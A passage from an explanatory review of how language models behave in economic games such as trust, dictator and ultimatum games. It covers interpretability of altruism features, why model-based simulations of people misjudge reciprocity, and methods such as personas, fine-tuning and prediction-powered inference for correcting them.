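The antisocial copies were willing to take a risk on a device but not on a person with an identical record, so their caution was about people's intentions rather than a general reluctance to send money. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo 3.1 32B, antisocial copies again sent more to an exploitative device than to an exploitative person. Unlike in Qwen, the prosocial copies sent the device more than the antisocial copies did.

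The experiment shows that training a model on text about people's motives can change how much it trusts others. A small amount of such text may be enough, since the model's stated beliefs shifted even when antisocial documents made up only 1 percent of the training text. The evidence about reciprocity is less direct. The model always moved first, and the records described how the other player had treated someone else, so Kumar and colleagues measured trust rather than gratitude. In a version where the other player could not give anything back, the copies trained on prosocial documents gave more to AI users on average, but the results for copies trained on antisocial documents varied considerably between training runs.

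Training could have taught GPT-4 to expect selfish motives in the same way, but that expectation would explain its behavior in only one of the two games in which a kind move made it much less generous.

Models can also fail to act in line with a motive. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) assigned models motives such as greed or selflessness in the ultimatum game. A selfless proposer should keep no more than 30 percent of the total, but newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, didn't consistently do so. Similarly, a model may understand that someone has been kind but not act on it.

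### What happens inside one model

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, by Shuhuai Zhang and colleagues, looks for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small post-trained model, that affect giving. In the dictator game, the model gave away an average of 46.4 percent with a neutral prompt, 49.1 percent when the prompt called it a "generous" decision maker, and 22.1 percent when the prompt called it "selfish."

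As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Many concepts share the same numbers, so a single number rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate program that translates each list into a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Many features correspond to something recognizable. For example, one feature might make words such as "split" and "equal" more likely.

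Zhang and colleagues looked for features that separated the generous prompt from the selfish one. They required each feature to differ in the same direction across nine pairs of prompts, so that the results would not depend on one wording. They kept the 2,048 strongest features, about 0.02 percent of the total. Most of those they kept were in the model's middle layers.

They next checked when these features were active on other tasks. They labeled 327 features "System 1" because these were relatively more active on quick judgments, such as whether a sentence is positive, and 328 "System 2" because these were relatively more active on problems with several steps, such as math word problems. Features that promoted words about fairness were mostly in the System 2 group, while those that promoted words about self-interest were in both groups.

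To test whether these features affect giving, Zhang and colleagues kept the generous prompt but replaced the values of some features with those recorded under the selfish prompt. Swapping the System 2 features, which are linked to deliberate reasoning, cut the average gift by 10.3 percentage points. Swapping the System 1 features cut it by 1.0 point, and swapping an equally large random set of unlabeled features cut it by 0.6. The average gifts under the two prompts differed by 27 points, so the System 2 features accounted for more than a third of the gap.

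This doesn't contradict the finding that reasoning reduces giving, because the swap set the System 2 features to their "selfish" values and didn't change how much the model reasoned. The model answered without writing out any reasoning.

The researchers combined the differences in the labeled features into a single direction and added it to the model's internal numbers under a neutral prompt. In the trust game, this raised the average investment from 16.4 to 43.2 percent of the stake. Subtracting the direction lowered the average to 2.8 percent. Adding it had almost no effect on the model's answers to three trick math questions, so it did not simply make the model produce larger numbers.

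The direction seems closer to fairness than to kindness. In the ultimatum game, pushing the model toward generosity raised its offers, but also raised the lowest offer it would accept. A player who had only become kinder would accept lower offers. The model also gave away almost half its money in the dictator game but invested only a sixth in the trust game, where some of the money could come back. Its equal splits may therefore come more from a norm about dividing money than from general generosity.

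These experiments locate features that influence giving, but they do not show when the model acquired them, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already finished training. The features could have formed during post-training, or they could have formed earlier, while the base model learned to predict text, with post-training changing only how strongly they affect the answer. Running the same swaps on the base version would help distinguish these possibilities. The features also come from a contrast between two persona words, so they may help the model follow an instruction to be generous without determining how much it usually gives. The model never played the trustee, so the results do not show how it repays kindness.

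### Separate causes for fairness and weak reciprocity

Training could easily teach a model to split money equally without teaching it to repay kindness. A model can split $10 equally if it knows the total and a familiar rule. Repaying kindness is harder because the model has to compare what the other player did with what that player could have done, infer a motive and then change its own choice.

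Several results suggest that fairness in dividing money is separate from other kinds of cooperation. DeepSeek-V3 gave away 48.8 percent in Li and Shirado's dictator game but cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o to act rationally and another to act morally. The moral copy invested and returned money at high rates in trust games, but both copies always proposed an equal split in the ultimatum game, despite their very different training goals. The rational copy may have done so simply because lower offers are more likely to be refused.

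Human ratings are the most plausible cause of equal splits, especially if models also put little weight on imaginary money. They do not explain weak reciprocity well, because people who approve of fairness usually approve of gratitude too. GPT-4 tended to offer more compensation to customers who had praised a company, as one would expect if it had also learned from ratings to reward kindness.

Weak reciprocity may not need a special cause, because people in Charness and Rabin's games rarely rewarded kindness either. But GPT-4 became less generous after a kind move, which does need explaining. If it had not detected the kindness, its choices would have stayed the same, so either it misclassified the move as hostile or the longer prompt changed its answer for some other reason.

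Researchers could use existing models to look for separate causes. OLMo 3 7B, one of the model families in *Coopshift*, is available as a base model, after supervised fine-tuning, and after preference training. Each version could play Charness and Rabin's games with no earlier move, after a kind move, and after a neutral move described at the same length. If equal splits became common at one stage and the response to kindness changed at another, these two parts of GPT-4's profile would probably have different origins.

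## How the pattern distorts simulations of people, and what corrects it

A language model that shares too readily or misreads kindness can mislead researchers who use it in place of people, even if every simulated answer looks reasonable. Existing methods can bring models' average choices closer to people's and make simulated people differ more from one another, but no one appears to have shown that any of these methods makes a model repay kindness as people do.

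### From simulated subjects to simulated societies

In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023, since updated with two co-authors), the economist John Horton proposed treating a language model as a simulated person, which he called *Homo silicus*. Economists already give *Homo economicus*, an imaginary and perfectly rational person, money, information and goals, then work out what he would do. Horton argues that a researcher can do the same with a language model by running the scenario instead of solving equations. He reasons that developers design models to respond to text much as a person would, and that the training text contains a great deal of social information, from everyday talk about shopping and bargaining to most published social science.

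One of the paper's experiments starts from a 1986 survey question about a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. About 82 percent of people called this unfair. Horton and his co-authors put the question to GPT-4 agents, varying their political identity (six options) and the size of the price increase (four options), neither of which the original survey had varied. Socialist agents judged the store more harshly than libertarian agents did, and most agents found larger increases less fair.

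Horton and his co-authors recommend such simulations mainly as pilots and say the results still need to be confirmed in experiments with people. A researcher can use a simulation to find out which wordings matter and estimate how many people the real experiment will need, in a few minutes and at little cost.

Newer simulations put many agents together. *SocioVerse2* (2026) includes a version of Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which 400 agents on a grid decide whether to move depending on who their neighbors are. Across ten tasks, agents run by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B scored between 0.885 and 0.900 for agreement with the classic rule-based versions. Separate runs of the rule-based versions scored only about 0.01 higher for agreement with one another. But the classic rule is a theory, not data on how people move, so a high score doesn't show that the agents behave like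 people.

Lifelike transcripts can lead researchers to think a simulation is more accurate than it is. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) argues that role-playing methods mostly aim for agents that stay in character and give sensible reasons. A faithful simulation also needs agents whose decisions respond to incentives, limits and norms the way people's do.

### A trust market

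A simple market shows how a biased preference becomes a wrong conclusion. All the results in this example are calculated, not observed. An investor sends $1 to a trustee, the dollar triples on the way, and the trustee returns a share r of the $3. For each dollar sent, the investor gains

3r − 1

dollars, and breaks even when r is one third. In Johnson and Mislin's meta-analysis, human trustees return about 37 percent, which gives investors a gain of 11 percent. GPT-4 returned half in Leng and Yuan's trust game, which would give them 50 percent. Simulated investors who learn from experience would therefore discover that trust pays very well, when among people it barely pays.

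Suppose a government is considering a public register of trustees who keep everything. Among people, the register would raise repayment from 37 to 50 percent and investors' gains from 11 to 50 percent. In the simulation, trustees return half with or without the register, so the researcher would conclude that the reform is useless.

This mistake arises because the simulated trustees always return half. If the model overstated repayment by 13 percentage points in every condition, it would predict a rise from 50 to 63 percent. Both levels would be wrong, but the estimated effect of the reform would be right. A model that follows a fixed norm is therefore more misleading about reforms than one that is too generous by a constant amount.

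Simulations can also go wrong when the average is right. The table compares four kinds of error in the same market.

| Error | People | Simulation | Wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong average | Trustees return 37% | Trustees return 50% | Trust already pays well |
| Too little variation | 74% of trustees return half and 26% return nothing | Every trustee returns 37% | Checking a trustee's record is pointless |
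| Wrong response to a treatment | A kind message raises repayment from 37% to 42% | The message lowers repayment from 37% to 32% | Kind messages make investors lose money |
| Errors that grow over rounds | $10 becomes $28 after ten rounds | $10 becomes $577 after ten rounds | Trust soon makes investors rich |

In the second row, people and simulated trustees return the same amount on average. But an investor who could check people's records and avoid those who return nothing would gain 50 percent instead of 11, and the simulation would not show this improvement. In the third row, the message would raise investors' gains to 26 percent among people but turn them into a 4 percent loss in the simulation. In the last row, investors reinvest everything each round, and the simulated investor has 35 percent more than the human one after one round and 20 times as much after ten.

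### Predictions that are too generous

A researcher can ask a model to choose in a game or to predict what people would choose, and the two answers can be very different. In most of the experiments on fairness and reciprocity, researchers asked models to choose.

In *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models' ability to predict*, Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2025) collected 106 sets of instructions from dictator-game experiments with people in 12 countries to test how well chatbots predict people's choices. The predictions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o included the three main kinds of people: those who keep everything, split equally or give everything away. Both models overestimated altruism and underestimated self-interest. Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing did not reproduce even the general pattern.

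A preprint of this study, *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, gives figures for GPT-4 on a slightly larger set of 108 instructions. The prompt asked the model to imagine 1,000 people in a given country and estimate how many would make each choice. In the 94 standard dictator games, GPT-4 predicted an average gift of 42.4 percent, compared with an actual 30.6 percent. Its prediction was too high in 74 of them. For 41 experiments, Capraro and his co-authors could also compare the whole distribution:

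| Gift | People | GPT-4's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |
| Any other amount | 30.9% | 40.4% |

When GPT-4 plays the dictator itself, it gives close to half on average. When asked to predict what people will give, it produces a varied population, but with fewer equal splits than people actually make. The predictions are still too optimistic, this time because they include too many people who give everything away. The way the researchers recorded the answers may account for some of the missing equal splits. If GPT-4 gave one number for a range of gifts, the researchers spread that number evenly over the range, which would dilute any peak at half.

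A model can predict how a treatment changes people's choices more accurately than it predicts the choices themselves. In six of the experiments, dictators could transfer either everything or nothing, and only the verb in the instructions changed. Among people, 5 percent chose the generous option when the instructions called it "boosting" the other player, and 29 percent chose it when the instructions called the selfish option "stealing." GPT-4 predicted 36.8 and 55 percent. Both figures are far too high, but the predicted difference of 18 points is fairly close to the actual 24. GPT-4 missed some other effects, such as people being much less generous when the verb was "boost" than when it was "donate."

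### Simulated respondents who see better motives

Repaying kindness and punishing unkindness both depend on judging why someone acted. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) tested how simulated survey respondents judge motives. They matched the respondents to a human sample by age, gender and student status. Each respondent read about a physician who discovers that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided. The physician either stays silent or reports the colleague to the clinic, the authorities or a newspaper. Respondents then rated the physician's possible motives on a six-point scale.

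When the physician reported the fraud, the open model Gemma 4 12B rated his concern for others about one point higher than people did, his self-interest about one point lower, and his wish to harm the colleague about half a point to a point lower. Four Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, differed from people in the same directions by varying amounts, as did five models from an earlier study, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Gemma rated a physician who stayed silent lower than people did on every motive, so the models' ratings were not favorable to everyone.

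The difference was larger when respondents wrote their own explanations of a similar case at an insurance company. People mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues in 8.5 to 16.3 percent of answers, depending on how the employee had acted. Gemma did so in at most 1 percent. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma mentioned such a wish in 55 to 93 percent of answers. Gemma can therefore explain an act as malicious, but it rarely does so unless the case includes a motive.

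To test whether Gemma represented motives that its ratings left out, Wu and Shi used linear probes, simple formulas trained to detect a motive from the numbers inside a model. For self-interest and the wish to harm, the probe readings were as low as the ratings suggested. For duty and concern for others, the ratings were higher than the probe readings. These biases need different remedies. Adjusting a model's answers to match human data could correct the inflated ratings of duty and concern, but better questions can't elicit a suspicion of malice that the model doesn't represent.

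Wu and Shi also strengthened the signal for each harmful motive inside Gemma. This brought its ratings of both motives close to the human level, but increased its overestimate of concern for others from 0.53 points to as much as 1.15. No single adjustment reproduced the human ratings as a whole.

The study involved no money, so we can only infer how the bias would affect reciprocity. Investors who assume good motives might trust too much, and players who rarely suspect malice might retaliate too little. But as bystanders, several models punish unfair splits more readily than people do, so a charitable view of motives doesn't always lead to leniency.

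### Too little variation and wrong responses

In the snow-shovel experiment, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 100 times for about half of the 24 combinations of political identity and price. Models' answers also varied much less than people's in some trust games. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of fifteen comparisons of models and people in strategic games, lists a market experiment with a similar result. The literature review in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* concludes that models become more predictable as they become more capable, so newer models may not vary more by themselves.

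Each simulated person may also be too consistent. Wang and colleagues gave four models 25 choices about dividing points between themselves and another player, with a different exchange rate each time. They scored how well each set of choices fitted some stable preference, with 1 as a perfect fit. GPT-4o scored 0.994 and DeepSeek-V3 0.999, while human averages in comparable experiments range from 0.860 to 0.967. Giving the models different personas changed what they preferred but not how consistent they were, so a population of personas would still lack ordinary human mistakes.

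Wrong responses to a treatment are harder to notice, because the results in each condition may look plausible. Han, Battu and colleagues (2025), in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents*, used language models to repeat a human experiment in which players faced a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbors over many rounds. People cooperated more when they kept the same neighbors than when the experimenters kept reshuffling them, whereas GPT-4 cooperated more when the neighbors were reshuffled. A researcher using GPT-4 to test whether stable relationships help cooperation would have reached the wrong conclusion.

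GPT-4 did respond to some features of the network. It cooperated a lot when each player had few neighbors and cooperation was worth more, and much less in denser networks. GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time whatever the conditions. These comparisons with people used only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but newer models also respond wrongly. Only five of the ten models that Polachek and colleagues tested offered more when the other player could refuse, though differences between the two prompts may explain part of this. GPT-4 also responded in the wrong direction when it became less generous after a kind move.

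### When errors grow, and when they cancel out

In a simulation with several rounds, mistakes in one round carry into the next. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) calls this "simulation drift." In its experiments, the models simulated people's changes of opinion less accurately as the starting opinions moved further from those of real people. A long debate between agents would tend to produce such opinions, so its later rounds should be less reliable than its first. The study did not involve money games.

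Simulated groups can reproduce human group results even when the individual agents do not behave like people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) placed nine open-weight models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas on the same networks as a human experiment. Cooperation in the simulated groups developed over the rounds as it had in the human groups. Individual agents, however, varied less than people did, and their willingness to cooperate depended differently on their neighbors' behavior.

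That difference matters for reciprocity, even if total cooperation is right. A calculated example shows why. Suppose that each player cooperates with probability

a + b · x

where x is the share of neighbors who cooperated in the last round, a is the player's basic willingness to cooperate, and b is how strongly the player responds to others. Cooperation settles at a / (1 − b). With a = 0.20 and b = 0.50, it settles at 40 percent, and with a = 0.36 and b = 0.10, it also settles at 40 percent. The two groups look identical until someone changes the game. A subsidy that raises a by 0.10 lifts cooperation to 60 percent in the more responsive group but only to 51 percent in the other, because fewer players there follow their neighbors' example.

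The best match with human play in a large set of one-round games comes from *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025). The study used 121 games that more than 500 people had played at a games festival in Barcelona. In each game, two players decided at the same time whether to cooperate. Mutual cooperation always paid 10 points and mutual defection 5, but the payoffs when only one player cooperated varied between games. The games included versions of the prisoner's dilemma and others in which cooperating was clearly the best choice.

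Across these games, Llama 3.1 8B's cooperation rates had a correlation of 0.89 with people's, even though it was given no personas. Llama cooperated 40 percent of the time overall, compared with 48 percent for people. Results varied widely by model. Mistral 7B cooperated 72 percent of the time, and Qwen 2.5 7B mostly followed the predictions of standard game theory.

When the researchers asked Llama directly for its choice, the answers looked almost random. The human pattern appeared only after they led the model through several steps of reasoning and used Qwen to discard illogical answers. The human results were already known while they refined this procedure, so their preregistered predictions for new games will be a stronger test. The games also can't test reciprocity, because players acted only once and without knowing the other's choice.

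### Fitting personas to human choices

A researcher can look for instructions that make a model act more like people, and an early version of Horton's study suggested one way to do this. By default, the most advanced GPT-3 model always chose the larger total payoff in Charness and Rabin's dictator games. According to Cera Palatsi and colleagues, matching people required a mixture of about 52 percent selfish agents, 32 percent who cared about the total payoff and 15 percent who disliked inequality. In the trust market, mixing trustees who return half with trustees who return nothing could likewise correct both the average and the variation.

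Instructions that match one set of results may not predict others, because a researcher who tries enough instructions will almost always find some that match. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels. Both receive what they request, and a player who requests exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. GPT-4o requested 19 in 87 percent of runs, compared with 12 percent of people. A mixture of agents told to always pick particular numbers reproduced the human results perfectly, but it predicted people's choices in two variants of the game worse than GPT-4o did with no instructions.

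Manning and Horton therefore base their personas on a theory of what drives people's choices, then test them on games they did not use for fitting. For social preferences, they gave GPT-4o personas scored from 1 to 10 on three traits: efficiency (concern for the total payoff), self-interest and inequity aversion. They searched for three personas that together came closest to people's choices in six of Charness and Rabin's dictator games. One of the three scored 10 for self-interest, 1 for efficiency and 2 for inequity aversion.

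As a control, they repeated the search with three irrelevant traits: fondness for the television show *New Girl*, passion for taxidermy, and swimming ability. The table gives the average error, which is the gap in percentage points between the share of people and the share of agents who chose a given option.

| Games | GPT-4o without a persona | Fitted personas | Irrelevant personas |
|---|---|---|---|
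| Six dictator games used for fitting | 42 | 20 | no improvement |
| 20 response games, player A | 52 | 17 | about the same as without a persona |
| 20 response games, player B | 29 | 15 | slightly better than without a persona |
| Eight new three-player games | 25.9 | 20.6 | 26.4 |

The researchers knew of no published experiment that had used the three-player games, and 494 people played them for real money. In one game, a player could take $1 and give the other two 75 cents each, or take 50 cents and give them $1 each. The fitted personas were more accurate than GPT-4o alone, but by much less than in the older games.

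The improvement also looks smaller when compared with a simple forecast that half of the people will choose each option. Across the 20 response games, this forecast has an average error of 21 points for player A and 27 for player B, according to the human results that Manning and Horton reproduce. GPT-4o without a persona was less accurate than the forecast in both roles. The fitted personas were clearly more accurate than the forecast for player B, but only slightly more accurate for player A. In the three-player games, the forecast would be more accurate than the fitted personas if people's choices were, on average, within about 16 points of an even split in the seven games where they did not all agree.

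The average error in the response games can't show whether the personas correct the model's errors in reciprocity, even though the games include kind and unkind moves. In five of the games, player B has the same choice, between 400 for each player and 750 for A with 375 for B. People chose the second division 38 or 39 percent of the time after a kind move, and 7 or 18 percent after an unkind one. An agent that ignored A's move and chose the second division 38 percent of the time in all five games would have an average error of about 10 percentage points, which is less than the fitted personas' average error for player B across all 20 games.

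None of the three traits describes a response to kindness either. A researcher could add a trait that does, fit it to choices people make when no one has moved before them and choices they make after another player's kind move, and check whether the difference carries over to new games. So far, the evidence supports using fitted personas to correct distributional preferences, but not reciprocity.

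### Training on human choices

Unlike a persona, fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on new examples. If those examples are the decisions of individual people, fine-tuning can correct both the average and the variation of the model's choices. The usual method rewards the model for giving a high probability to what each person did, so the model does best when its probabilities equal the shares of people who made each choice. If 36 percent of dictators give nothing, the model should learn to give nothing 36 percent of the time.

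The researcher must also sample answers at a temperature of 1 to reproduce these shares, because a lower temperature would produce the common choices too often. Training only on the average gift would not teach the model how gifts vary.

Fine-tuning does not always work. Manning and Horton cite a 2024 study by Gao and colleagues in which models still favored 19 shekels in the request game after fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues had also tried different prompts and demographic personas. A model may need much more data, or more varied data, to learn how people reason rather than just a few typical answers.

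The kind of data matters even more for reciprocity. Ordinary trust games show how much trustees return, but not how much of it is a response to kindness. Fine-tuning on them could therefore bring a model's repayments to the human average without making it respond to kindness as people do. Separating the two would require data from controlled games like Cox's. The right target is also uncertain, because a later online replication found no clear sign of the positive reciprocity that Cox reported.

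### Combining simulated answers with real ones

A researcher can also leave the model as it is and use a smaller human experiment to correct its results. One such method, called prediction-powered inference, starts with the average of a large number of simulated answers. It then adds the average difference between the real and simulated answers for the people who took part:

corrected average = average simulated answer + average of (real answer − simulated answer)

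In the trust market, the model predicts that every trustee will return 50 percent. If 100 real trustees return an average of 37 percent, the correction is −13 points, which brings the average down to 37 percent and removes the effect of the model's overestimate.

In this example, however, the simulation has saved nothing. The model gives the same answer for everyone, so the differences vary exactly as much as the real answers do, and the researcher needs just as many people as without the model. Simulated answers help only if they differ between people in the right way. In the ideal case, with unlimited simulated answers weighted as well as possible, the number of people needed falls to a fraction

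1 − c²

of the original, where c is the correlation between each person's real and simulated answers. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce 100 people to 75, and a correlation of 0.8 would reduce them to 36. The low variation in many models' answers therefore limits how much money this method can save.

The method can also correct a model's wrong response to a treatment, but only if people take part in every condition. Suppose the researcher tests 100 people without the public register and none with it, then applies the same correction of −13 points to both conditions. The corrected repayment rate is 37 percent in each, so the reform still appears to have no effect. Testing people with the register as well would reveal the rise to 50 percent. To correct a model's reciprocity, a researcher would need people's choices after both a kind act and a neutral one. No published study appears to have done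 this for reciprocity.

Manning and Horton also point out that the formal guarantee behind such methods requires human data that played no part in building the model, and that developers rarely disclose enough about their training data to confirm this. They propose defining a large family of games in advance, drawing some at random, and collecting new human choices for those. The accuracy measured on the sample then applies, within a known margin of error, to the whole family.

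They tried this on 1,500 games drawn from 883,320 variations of the shekel game, and collected usable answers from 4,249 people. Agents whose instructions described how many steps ahead they reason assigned people's actual choices about 1.5 times the probability that GPT-4o did without instructions. This is good evidence that fitted agents can predict behavior in new games, but these games test strategy, not fairness. A similar family of games, in which players face the same choice after a kind, unkind or neutral move, would test whether a correction works for reciprocity.
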